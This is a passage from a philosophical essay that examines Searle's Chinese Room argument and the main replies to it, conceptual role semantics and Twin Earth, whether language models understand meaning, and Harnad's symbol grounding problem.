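4. Therefore programs do not constitute minds and are not sufficient for them.

In this version, the man in the room serves only to support the axiom that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. He has all the syntax without any of the meaning, but one example can't establish a principle about every possible system. Searle did not rely on the example alone. He said the axiom was at one level true by definition, and later in the same article he called it a logical truth, which would not need the story to support it.

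Searle's argument resembles Fodor's case of the war and the chess game. Suppose that shuffling the symbols did produce Chinese thoughts. The man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking through the window decides that they are stock market predictions. Searle asks which meaning the system is "giving off" now, and concludes that it has no meaning of its own. Like the permutation proof, this shows only that the rules don't select one reading.

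Some critics also dispute the axiom that programs are purely formal. The philosopher Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that a program also makes a machine do things, and that these effects give the program "a toehold in semantics". Searle could accept that programs have effects and still ask why those effects should amount to meaning.

Searle meant the argument to refute only strong AI, the view that anything running the right program *must* have a mind, whatever it is made of, because there is nothing more to having a mind. He did not claim that computers can't think. Brains think, and he used the word "computer" loosely enough to include them, because a computer can in principle simulate a brain. He also left open whether only living things can think, a question he regarded as "up for grabs".

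### Brains, stomachs and simulations

Searle thought there must be a biological explanation for why he understands English and not Chinese. In his view, the causal powers of the brain produce aboutness, much as lactation produces milk. His 1990 article gives the example of thirst. A substance called angiotensin II makes neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and that firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. Searle expected the same sort of explanation for every mental state, including thoughts about mathematics.

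Searle compared the mind with the liquidity of water. No single molecule is liquid, but the behaviour of the molecules causes the liquidity, which is a real feature of the water and not an extra ingredient. He held that neurons cause thoughts in the same way, and that thoughts are features of the brain at a higher level than the neuron.

Searle argued that if brains cause minds, anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's in that respect. He compared this to an electric engine, which must match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast but can work quite differently inside. So a thinking machine need not contain neurons. Whether Martians could think with brains made of other stuff is an empirical question, like whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis. But Searle denied that a machine could get these powers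 just by running a program.

This is why Searle insisted that a simulation is not a duplicate. A computer model of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and a perfect model of digestion will not digest a pizza. He accused believers in strong AI of a hidden dualism, the doctrine that the mind is separate from the body. They accepted that a program could not digest food but expected one to produce thoughts, as if thinking had nothing essential to do with the physical brain.

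Searle's comparison of simulated understanding to simulated rain and digestion works against the view that a good enough model of a thing is always the thing itself. But it doesn't show that understanding is like rain or digestion. A computer that simulates a clerk adding up a bill, by contrast, does produce the correct total, which the customer can pay. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like digesting or more like adding.

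### The luminous room

In the same issue of *Scientific American*, the philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990) replied to Searle in *Could a Machine Think?* They agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, but objected that he was not entitled to assume his axiom about syntax and semantics, which in their view carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion. AI researchers were trying to find out whether the right arrangement of symbols could produce understanding, and Searle began by assuming that it could not.

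Paul and Patricia Churchland's "Could a Machine Think?" presents an argument parallel to Searle's, directed against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are sufficient for it. It concludes that electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. To support the third premise, an imaginary critic of Maxwell describes a man in a dark room who waves a magnet up and down. Maxwell's theory implies that the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

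Maxwell was still right. The man is waving the magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so the waves he makes are too long and too weak for human eyes. The darkness of the room was no evidence about the nature of light, and Churchland and Churchland think the apparent lack of understanding in Searle's room is likewise no evidence about meaning. People have often been wrong about what a phenomenon could consist of. In the eighteenth century, Bishop Berkeley found it unintelligible that sound could consist of waves in the air.

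Searle answered that the two cases differ. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists can discover how those effects add up to light. The only effect of symbols, considered only as symbols, is to produce the next step when the machine is running, so there is nothing left to discover about their effects. A computer's hardware has other effects, such as heat and a humming noise, and it might conceivably also give off consciousness. But anyone who appeals to the hardware has given up strong AI, the view that the hardware doesn't matter.

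This reply leaves out the possibility that understanding consists in a pattern of causes, whatever material it occurs in. A running program has such a pattern because its states cause one another, as Chalmers's account of implementation requires, and the same pattern can occur in silicon or in water pipes. A defender of strong AI can therefore disregard the material without treating symbols as mere abstractions. This position may be false, but it isn't contradictory, so Searle can't dismiss it as a matter of logic.

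The luminous room gives no reason to believe that rules for symbols can yield meaning. Maxwell had equations that predicted the speed of light, but nobody in 1990 had a comparable theory of how such rules would produce meaning. Churchland and Churchland themselves thought that rule-based AI had poor prospects, because it had performed badly at tasks that brains do quickly.

### Bits of paper

Daniel Dennett thought Searle's story works by misdirection. Searle had mocked the idea that adding "bits of paper" to a man who knows no Chinese might produce an understanding of it. In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett proposed replacing the bits of paper with the Library of Congress and its entire staff, which makes it sound less silly that the whole could do something the man cannot. He thought this description was also fairer, since a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker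 would have to be many orders of magnitude larger than any that existed.

Searle replied that the system, however large, can no more attach meaning to the symbols than the man can.

Dennett was right about the scale. GPT-3 uses nearly all of its hundred billion or more weights for each token it produces. A man who did one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need over three thousand years to produce a single token. No one can really imagine being that man, so people's intuitions about what such a process could or couldn't amount to are unreliable. But his ignorance of Chinese doesn't depend on what anyone can imagine, and he would still be unable to read the question after three thousand years of multiplication.

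Searle and Dennett argued again after Searle published a review in 1995, also in The New York Review of Books. Dennett held that all three of Searle's axioms are false on the readings the argument needs, and that progress in understanding the mind would come from finding some "dead obvious intuition" that is mistaken. Searle answered that Dennett had turned an argument about meaning into one about consciousness. He also accused Dennett of assuming the point in dispute, that anything that behaves as if it had a mind must have one.

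### What "causal powers" rules out

In his 1982 letter, Dennett also pressed Searle on his positive view. Searle had conceded in conversation that a program running on silicon could, in principle, control a human body in all its activities exactly as a brain does. Dennett called these abilities control powers and asked what other powers of the brain could matter. If they are physical, outsiders should be able to detect their effects. If they show up only in the subject's own awareness, Searle begins to look like a dualist himself. Dennett had titled his first commentary on the paper *The milk of human intentionality* (1980), and in the letter he wrote that Searle sometimes seemed to think of aboutness as a marvellous fluid that the brain secretes.

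Searle denied that there was any fluid. He replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed, though they work on different principles. Two systems could likewise behave alike when only one of them had mental states. This fairly answers the charge of dualism, because the differences between the locomotives are physical and anyone can find them by looking inside. But both locomotives pull the train, whereas only one of the two systems would have mental states. Searle needed a difference inside the machine that determines whether it understands, and he didn't say what it was.

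Churchland and Churchland make the same complaint. They point out that brains smell bad when they rot, harbour certain slow viruses and turn yellow when treated with a particular enzyme. A thinking machine presumably needs none of these powers, just as an aeroplane doesn't need to lay eggs to fly. It needs only the relevant powers, and research has to establish which those are. The Churchlands doubt that it will need the brain's particular chemicals. At the California Institute of Technology, Carver Mead and his colleagues had used electronic circuits to build an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea (the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals). The chips contained no neurochemicals, but they responded to real light and sound with output very like that of the organs they copied.

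Searle's statements about which materials can support aboutness don't quite agree. In 1980 he wrote that a computer built out of pebbles or plumbing would be made of "the wrong kind of stuff" for it. By 1990 he required only that a machine have the relevant powers, whether it was made of silicon, beer cans or anything else. The later position is easier to defend, but it excludes much less. Because it doesn't identify the powers, it gives no way to determine whether a given robot or chip has them. It does exclude machines whose only claim to aboutness is that they run a program, but for that Searle relies on the earlier argument about syntax, so the appeal to biology adds no independent support.

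### How anyone knows that anyone understands

According to the other-minds reply, our only evidence that other people understand Chinese is their behaviour, so if a computer behaves just as well, we must credit it with understanding too if we are to be consistent. Turing had similarly proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if it could pass for a human in typed conversation, a criterion now known as the Turing test.

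Searle replied that the question is what people attribute to someone when they say that he understands, not how they know that he does. He argued that if someone can run a program and produce the right answers without understanding, then understanding must be something else. Just as physics assumes that physical objects exist, the study of the mind assumes that minds exist and that people can know about them.

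Searle is right that evidence for a mind is different from the mind itself. But the reply also raises the practical problem of how to tell a system that has a mind from one that only behaves as if it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who say that what we take for granted about our own species could be false of others, and that a visiting alien who spoke fluent Chinese would offer the same evidence as a robot. Searle could appeal to some evidence besides behaviour. He thought people credit dogs with mental states partly because they can't otherwise make sense of a dog's behaviour, and partly because dogs are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, a nose and skin. He agreed that it would be rational to credit a convincing robot with a mind too, until we learned that a formal program fully accounted for its behaviour.

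This works for dogs but not for Searle's Martians, who might think with quite different stuff. Finding that a Martian's brain runs a program would not settle the matter, because Searle held that human brains run any number of programs too. We would have to know whether the program was the whole explanation or whether the Martian's chemistry also contributed, and that would require a theory of causal powers, which Searle didn't have.

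### Language models in the room

By the time Searle died in 2025, people were applying his argument to machines that hold fluent conversations in Chinese. He had extended it to neural networks in 1990, arguing that although their units work in parallel, one person with enough time could do the same calculations one after another and would learn no Chinese from them.

Recent papers use the Chinese Room in different ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as the classic argument on whether a model understands what it reads and writes. A footnote calls Searle's framing tendentious because it treats a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as unintelligible. This objection concerns only his choice of example, since the argument works with any language the reader doesn't know. In 1990 Searle himself began by asking readers to think of such a language. *Do Large Language Models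 Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses the room to illustrate the limits of symbol manipulation, but not to deny that machines could match human intelligence. It adds that if a machine ever did understand, people could miss it, because real understanding might be indistinguishable from the simulated kind.

In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) uses a thought experiment about ambiguity to reach a conclusion close to Searle's. He argues that language models, as developers now build and train them, cannot tie words to definite concepts and so cannot understand their own dialogues. Like the bored man's chess game, this argument works only if the relations among words are all that helps fix their meaning. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* rejects Searle's argument altogether because he never defined understanding and could therefore dismiss any success as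 not real understanding.

Kim gives the most detailed recent criticism in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*. He argues that the story persuades people because it pictures AI as following rules that an outside author wrote in advance, with each symbol an isolated mark. That was a reasonable picture in 1980, but language models get their rules from training, and their internal states place related words near one another. Kim cites a small network that learned to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock face, using a wave-based method that nobody had written into it. He doesn't conclude that such systems understand, but thinks that understanding has several dimensions and that a system may have some and lack others.

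Kim's point weakens the intuition more than it weakens the argument, as he partly concedes. Once training is over, a network's weights are numbers that could be printed in a very long book, and Searle could work through them by hand without learning what any Chinese word means, whoever wrote the book. But the book's origin may affect whether the numbers have content, because weights trained on human writing have a history that connects them to real hamburgers, which an arbitrary rulebook lacks.

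Kim also describes a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Emma Borg, who argues that language models' output has real meaning because it belongs to an existing human practice of communication. Borg distinguishes this meaning from the original aboutness of a mind. Searle could agree with much of this, since he never denied that the slips of paper leaving his room were good Chinese to the people who read them.

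## The answer that meaning lies in the organisation of the whole system

Defenders of strong AI can accept that the man in Searle's room does not understand Chinese. According to the systems reply, the whole system understands it, and the man is only one of its parts. In Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), he does the job of a computer's central processing unit, the chip that carries out a program's instructions. A number on a blackboard, say 17, records the machine's current state and determines which book of rules he uses for the next slip of Chinese text. Following book 17, he alters the marks on a scratch pad, writes his reply and changes the number to 193. The room's output depends on the books, the pad and the blackboard as much as on him.

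Block divides the reply into a negative claim and a positive one. The negative claim is that Searle's inference is invalid. Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even though Bill never has, and likewise a system that includes Bill may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. The positive claim, that the system does understand, needs separate support, because a flaw in Searle's argument is not evidence that anything in the room understands.

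### One body, two speakers

Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and the stock of symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means hamburger. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

This conclusion needs a new principle, that if a person doesn't understand something, nothing inside him does. The uranium example doesn't help here, because the system is now part of the man. The principle is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, who says that when people catch a cricket ball, modules in their minds solve difficult equations. Few cricketers could solve those equations, so a person can contain something with an ability that he lacks. Searle could reply that understanding is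 different, because nobody understands a remark without being aware of it. But that is a separate claim about consciousness, and his story doesn't establish it.

Block imagines the man following his memorised program as a nine-to-five job. If someone speaks to him in English during working hours, he asks them, in Chinese, to speak Chinese. At five o'clock he goes back to being an English speaker who finds Chinese unintelligible. Block thinks two intelligent systems share one body. The Chinese speaker may decide to become a magician and start making plans, but these have to wait until the next shift, and if the English speaker resigns, the Chinese speaker disappears. The English speaker isn't aware of the other's thoughts, but that doesn't prove there are none, because in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of the others.

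Searle had considered a version of this idea in 1980 and replied that the two subsystems are nothing like each other. He said the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this is how the Chinese subsystem looks to the English speaker, and the two sides disagree about whether there is more to it. Searle's better argument is that a stomach also processes information under some description. Anyone who thinks the Chinese subsystem understands because it has inputs, outputs and a program between them therefore seems committed to saying that the stomach understands too. To avoid this, defenders of the systems reply have to specify which kind of organisation matters.

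In a variant called the virtual mind reply, the one who understands is a new agent created by the running program, rather than the man or the whole system. Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested in 1980 that a program might create such an agent. Similarly, a games console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, though the console itself can't be both clever and stupid. The philosopher David Cole later pointed out that if someone asked the room in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers wouldn't give Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. He concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle.

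That seems right, but it doesn't show that the program creates any understanding. A novelist's characters can also differ from the novelist in height and in what they ate for breakfast, but writing the novel doesn't give them minds. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the virtual mind reply because he finds it very implausible that people carrying out an algorithm could produce a disembodied understanding that didn't affect their own awareness.

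### Water pipes and silicon neurons

One way to specify the right organisation is to copy it from a brain. In the brain simulator reply, the program reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she answers questions about the story. Searle thought this an odd proposal for believers in strong AI, whose whole idea was that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined the man operating a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction between two neurons. The man looks up which valves to open, and Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the two together don't either, since the man could in principle work the pipes in his imagination.

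The pipes give Searle weaker evidence than the original room did, because we can't ask them whether they understand Chinese, as we could ask the man. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, the case relies on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, points out that it is equally hard to believe that a hundred billion neurons could give rise to conscious experience, though they do.

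Chalmers tried to break this deadlock with an argument about gradual replacement. Suppose that a silicon copy of Chalmers exactly reproduced the causal pattern among his neurons but had no experience. Surgeons could turn him into the copy in small steps. They first replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did, using converters to turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. Then they replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly, and continue until no neurons are left. His behaviour never changes, because each chip does what its neuron would have done.

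If the silicon copy has no experience, then experience either vanished suddenly or faded as the neurons were replaced. If it vanished suddenly, swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, could turn all experience on and off. If it faded, then someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, could exclaim about the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game while experiencing only a tepid pink and a murky brown. Joe would be conscious and reason perfectly well, but he would be wrong about everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he accepts that the silicon copy has the same experiences as the original. He claims that the argument makes this conclusion plausible, not that it proves it. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if every conscious system had to be made of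 cells like ours, since the laws of nature might prevent any other material from having the required organisation.

Chalmers was writing about experience, but Zenon Pylyshyn had applied the same idea to meaning in 1980. If chips gradually replaced a person's brain cells, he wrote, the person would probably keep speaking exactly as before but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". It is hard to say which chip would make the person's word "hamburger" stop meaning hamburger, and this counts against the view that meaning depends on the chemistry of neurons. But it doesn't show that internal organisation is enough for meaning, because the person has the same eyes, hands and past throughout, so the word keeps all its connections to hamburgers.

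### How inferences could give words their meanings

The systems reply needs an account of how organisation produces meaning, and conceptual role semantics offers one. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, describes it as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in perception, thought and decision-making. The role includes what the representation would have done in other circumstances as well as what it does. The weak version holds that a state has some meaning because it plays a role in a person's psychology, and the stronger version adds that the role also determines which meaning it has.

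A state's conceptual role is only part of what it causes. Block (1986) compares it with the culinary role of herring, which includes whatever affects human dining but excludes other effects, such as amusing penguins. Similarly, a happy thought may improve someone's health, but that effect is not part of the thought's meaning.

Consider a small system that stores sentences and adds new ones by the following links.

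| Sentence | The system adds it after storing both | Once it is stored, the system adds |
|---|---|---|
| "p and q" | "p"; "q" | "p"; "q" |
| "Sam is a bachelor" | "Sam is a man"; "Sam has never married" | "Sam is a man"; "Sam has no wife" |
| "The fine is just" | "Sam broke the rule"; "Everyone who breaks it pays the same" | "Sam ought to pay"; "Sam has no right to complain" |

Suppose the machine receives "Sam is a bachelor and the fine is just". The first row of links lets it store the two halves separately. From these, it uses the other two rows to infer "Sam has no wife" and "Sam ought to pay". If it later learns that Sam has a wife, it has to withdraw "Sam is a bachelor" and the original conjunction, but it can keep its view of the fine.

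The account works very well for "and", which doesn't name anything we could point to in the world. Block suggests that to mean *and* by a word just is to find these inferences compelling. But the links still allow a second reading. If storing a sentence counted as rejecting it, the same links would fit "or", because anyone who rejects "p or q" must also reject "p" and reject "q". The two-voltage gate has the same ambiguity. We can exclude the second reading if the system acts on what it stores, for example by sending Sam a bill after storing "Sam ought to pay".

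"Bachelor" gets its meaning from links to "man" and "married", which have links of their own. "Justice" has more links, and they are more disputed, but learning the word does seem to consist largely in learning what counts as a reason for calling something just. Block learned the terms of Newtonian mechanics in a similar way. He met "mass", "force" and "energy" more or less together, with no definitions in words he already knew, and learned them by solving homework problems and explaining the behaviour of pendulums.

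Rapaport goes further and holds that syntax can be enough for understanding, a theory he calls "syntactic semantics". He counts any relation among symbols as syntax. When someone sees a hamburger, her mind works with an internal representation of it. If that representation and the word "hamburger" are both symbols in one system, the link between them is also a relation among symbols. On his view, a system with enough of these links would understand. This explains how a thinker can use meanings by relying only on what is in her head, but not why one of the internal symbols represents hamburgers.

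### Twin Earth

Links between words can also fail to distinguish different meanings. Block admits that if only defining inferences count, such as the one from "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal", then "cat" and "dog" get the same meaning. Similarly, a reinterpretation like the one in the permutation proof could make "1", "2" and "3" stand for 2, 4 and 6. Block answers by including perception and action in a word's role, since people say "two cats" when they see a pair of cats, not one or five.

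Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, from his 1975 essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'", challenges even this answer. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which looks and tastes like water, is XYZ rather than H₂O. A woman who knows no chemistry and her twin there both say "Water is wet", draw the same inferences from it and have the same sensations when they drink. Yet her word "water" refers to H₂O, while her twin's refers to XYZ. The two words play the same internal role, so something outside the speakers' heads must account for the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* counts Putnam's arguments among the earliest and most influential for the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings.

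Block accepts this and divides meaning into two factors. Narrow meaning is a word's conceptual role inside the thinker, while wide meaning also depends on what the word refers to. He imagines standing next to a swimming pool with his trousers on fire. He and his twin both think "Water puts out fires" and jump in. Their thoughts are about different liquids but have the same narrow meaning, which explains why they act alike. Narrow meaning also determines what a word would refer to in each setting, so the narrow meaning of "water" can be written as a function f, with f(Earth) = H₂O and f(Twin Earth) = XYZ. Similarly, everyone uses the word "I" by the same rule, but it refers to a different person depending on who says it.

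Jerry Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction". Removing colour from redness doesn't leave colourless redness, and Fodor thought that removing the world from meaning need not leave a kind of meaning. Block replies that he doesn't mind what people call the inner factor, as long as it explains some of what a theory of meaning has to explain. Fodor and Ernest LePore also asked what connects the two factors. Why couldn't a sentence have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true only if 3 is a prime number? Block says that everyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question. His reply is fair, but it means that his theory needs a separate account of reference.

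Gilbert Harman avoided the division by letting conceptual roles extend to the things people see and handle. In *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he argues that this was the original form of the theory. The twins' roles then differ, because one includes dealings with H₂O and the other dealings with XYZ. This handles Twin Earth, but it gives up the idea that internal organisation is enough for meaning.

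### If one link changes

Suppose one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't. If every inference contributes to meaning, they mean different things by "tiger", and also by "stripes", "zoo" and any other word connected to it. On this view, called holism, a change to one link changes every meaning in the network. Fodor and LePore argue that holism makes a psychology of meaning unworkable, because no two people would share a belief about tigers, and nobody could change her mind about tigers without changing what she means by "tiger".

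One repair is to let only some inferences fix meaning, such as the one from "tiger" to "animal". But it is hard to choose these inferences without the distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone and ordinary factual truths, which W. V. Quine had challenged. Block suggests choosing the inferences that explain a person's other uses of the word. He also suggests replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, just as decision theorists replaced plain belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. Two people who disagree about whether tigers are dangerous would then mean nearly the same thing by "tiger", which seems right. But the similarity is hard to measure. To compare two people's links for "tiger", one must first match their words for "animal" and "dangerous", whose meanings depend on further links.

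### Conceptual roles in language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply conceptual role theory to models trained on text. Critics had argued that such models have no meanings because they have no contact with the things words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill reply that many phrases, such as "aphid-sized accordion", are meaningful without referring to anything. They add that a postage stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or, among intelligent ants, consist of a scent. People can recognise these as stamps without having considered every case in advance, because they know that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Similarly, when credit cards arrived, everybody knew at once that they could be used to buy stamps. On this view, a model that has learned how stamps, letters, payment and delivery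 are related already has part of the meaning of "stamp".

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal these relations between concepts because people's concepts shaped the text, much as the moon's movements reveal the gravity that shapes them. They also cite work in which researchers aligned the word vectors of models trained on different languages, and could then translate between them without knowing beforehand which words corresponded. This suggests a way to measure similarity of role. It is also good evidence that patterns of use are distinctive enough to match words with words, though it doesn't show that they can match words with things. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They don't claim that models have everything people have, and they expect that perception and action would enrich a model's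 meanings.

A model trained on text may not learn inferential roles at all. Models rely on the distributional hypothesis, which *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) states as the idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. But "hot" and "cold" occur in very similar contexts, even though "The soup is hot" rules out "The soup is cold". And "bachelor" often comes before "party", though being unmarried implies nothing about parties.

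These examples show that association is different from inference, but not that a trained model has only associations. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that, because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. To predict the last line of an unfamiliar proof, a model may have to work out what follows from the earlier lines, and success at advanced mathematics is hard to explain by word frequency alone. Millière and Buckner also report that a superficial change of wording can make a model's performance collapse, which suggests that some successes depend on shallow patterns. Piantadosi and Hill would settle such cases by examining how a model's internal states affect one another.

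Training text also contains false statements and bad arguments, so some of the links a model learns will be mistakes. Conceptual role theorists have to explain which links make up a word's meaning and which are errors in using it. The same problem arises with people. Saul Kripke asked what distinguishes someone who adds wrongly when he says that 57 + 65 = 5 from someone who correctly applies a different rule, which matches addition except that it gives 5 for those two numbers. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer, and Block describes conceptual role semantics as more a framework than a theory.

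### Where the inside is enough

Conceptual role is most convincing for logical words. It also explains much of what "force", "justice" and "postage stamp" mean, since knowing how to reason with these words matters more than having seen an example. It explains, too, how someone can believe that Superman flies and deny that Clark Kent does, though both names refer to the same man. It is least convincing for names and for words like "water", whose reference depends on what is actually in the world.

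Most words need connections both to other words and to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism, the view that a word's meaning comes from its role in inference, requires some interaction with the world, such as someone pointing and saying "This is a cat". Abstract words may depend on this interaction indirectly, through other words, as "postage stamp" depends on "letter" and "payment". A system whose words were connected only to other words would be like someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary alone.

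Internal links alone could improve Schank's program a great deal. If it connected "hamburger" to bread, beef, hunger and grills, its rules would no longer fit a torn sofa. But the word would have the same links on a planet where a different animal supplied the beef, and no rule about bread or grills would help the program pick out a hamburger from a tray of food.

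## Harnad's answer: words must be tied to sensing and acting

An obvious way to help Schank's program pick out a hamburger is to give it a camera and an arm. Researchers at Yale suggested something like this when Searle first presented the Chinese Room, in what became known as the robot reply. They imagined a computer inside a robot that could look around, walk, hammer nails and eat. They said such a robot would really understand things, unlike a program that only prints answers.

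### The man in the robot's head

Searle pointed out that this gives up part of strong AI, because it admits that understanding requires causal relations with the outside world as well as symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. As before, he receives Chinese symbols and follows his rulebook to hand back others. Unknown to him, some of the incoming symbols come from the camera, and some of the outgoing ones move the robot's legs. He still doesn't know what any of them mean, so he concluded that cameras and limbs add no understanding.

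Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford offered a combination reply. They imagined a robot that behaves exactly like a person and whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain, and they argued that the whole robot understands. Searle agreed that people would credit this robot with a mind until they learned how it worked. But if they found that a man in its head was matching symbols he couldn't read, he argued, they would see it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

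Harnad thinks Searle's Chinese Room argument works against programs but not against robots. In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad (1989) says that models that are not purely symbolic are immune to it. A program is the same whatever runs it, so Searle can run the computer's program himself and report whether he understands. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) calls this "Searle's Periscope" because it gives a view into a system whose mind, if it had one, would normally be hidden from others.

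The periscope doesn't work for transduction, the physical conversion of one form of energy into another. A retina turns light into nerve signals, but a man who calculates which signals a retina would send has not converted any light. Searle can therefore run the robot's program, but he can't become the whole robot by following rules, so his failure to understand shows only that one part of the robot doesn't understand. This brings back the systems reply. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, dismisses as "spooky stuff" the idea that a man who memorised a program would have a second mind in his head, but he thinks the systems reply could be correct for a robot.

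In an exchange with Harnad, Searle (1993) called this move ad hoc in *The Failures of Computationalism*. He thought Harnad had picked transduction because nobody can do it by following rules, not because of anything known about how brains produce thoughts. In another version of the same commentary, Searle tried to make himself the whole robot after all. He imagined that damage to his visual cortex had left him blind, but that the light-sensitive cells in his eyes still worked perfectly and served as the robot's camera. The transducers would then be part of him, and he would also run the program. When the robot announced in Chinese that it had just seen a big fat Buddha, Searle would have seen nothing.

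This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a program plus working transducers must produce visual experience. But Harnad claimed only that Searle's testimony can't rule out understanding in a robot, which allows for robots that understand nothing. He still needed to explain how sensing could give a symbol its meaning.

### The dictionary merry-go-round

The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad stated it in 1990, is how a system's symbols could have intrinsic meaning. He explained it with a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese.

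Suppose someone who speaks only English has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. She looks up one string of unfamiliar characters and finds only more of them, so looking words up never tells her what anything means. Harnad considered this version of the task difficult but not hopeless, because codebreakers and scholars of dead languages manage something like it. They draw on a first language and their knowledge of the world, count how often words occur, and guess what an ancient kingdom or an enemy government would be likely to write about.

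In the other version, the learner has to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. Harnad thought this was impossible, and closer to the position of a program that has only symbols. He said a bigger library wouldn't help, even one containing everything ever written in Chinese. That claim has become much more controversial now that language models learn from text on roughly that scale.

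Defenders of symbolic AI usually answered that symbols get their meanings when the system has the right connection to the world. Harnad agreed, but he thought they treated the connection as a minor engineering task, as if one could finish the mind first and add a camera later. Picking out horses in any position and any light is a large part of what a mind does. Harnad remarked that if every word in a definition already had such a connection, we would hardly need the definitions.

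Harnad didn't think every engineer had to solve the symbol grounding problem. An automated dictionary is useful even if its words aren't grounded. People who want to explain how minds work do have to solve it, though he suspected that grounding would also improve the performance of machines, especially robots.

### From icons to zebras

Harnad's proposed solution begins with two things people can do when they look at horses. They can discriminate, or judge whether two things are the same and how alike they are, and they can identify, or give a thing its right name. Harnad argued that these abilities need different internal states.

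Discrimination needs iconic representations. The icon of a horse is an internal copy that preserves the shape the horse casts on the retina. To compare two horses, the system in effect lays one icon over the other and registers how badly they match, which it can do without identifying either one.

Icons are not much use for identification because there are too many of them, and the icons of horses shade gradually into those of mules and donkeys. Identification needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from the things a learner might confuse with them. Those features depend on the alternatives. In a field of horses and horned cows, the absence of horns is enough to pick out the horses. If there are also mules, the learner needs another feature, perhaps the length of the ears.

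Some filters may be innate, but evolution couldn't have prepared us for every category we use, so Harnad thought we must learn most of our filters. He suggested that a neural network could do the learning. The network names icons and is corrected until it gives more weight to the features that go with "horse" and less to the others. It thus connects an arbitrary name to the objects that produce those icons.

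Neither icons nor filters are symbols, and Harnad didn't think that an icon means a horse, any more than the image in a camera does. Symbols come in when the system uses the names, and combines them into descriptions such as:

zebra = horse & stripes

Suppose a girl has learned to identify horses and stripes but has never seen or heard of a zebra. Someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes. When she later sees one at the zoo, it sets off both her "horse" filter and her "stripes" filter, and she recognises it as a zebra. Her word "zebra" was grounded before she reached the zoo, because it inherited its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". The same method can give her the word "unicorn", even though no unicorns exist to set off a filter, so it also addresses the old puzzle of how a word can be about something that does not exist.

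Harnad claimed that some names must be elementary, though not necessarily "horse", and that a speaker can build the rest by combining them with a few logical words such as "and", "not" and "all".

The filters also bear on Putnam's permutation proof. One can still reinterpret "horse" to refer to teaspoons and adjust the rest of the interpretation so that every sentence keeps its truth value. But horses, not teaspoons, set off the filter. This is a fact about the system and its surroundings rather than another sentence for Putnam to reinterpret, and it gives a reason to prefer the ordinary reading. Harnad went further and said that if a symbol system could discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, this capacity would fix their interpretation.

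### How many words need grounding

Harnad and his colleagues used real dictionaries to investigate how many words have to be learned directly if other words can inherit their grounding from them. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) represents each dictionary as a graph, in which each point is a word and an arrow runs from every word used in a definition to the word it defines. The graphs leave out function words such as "if" and "the".

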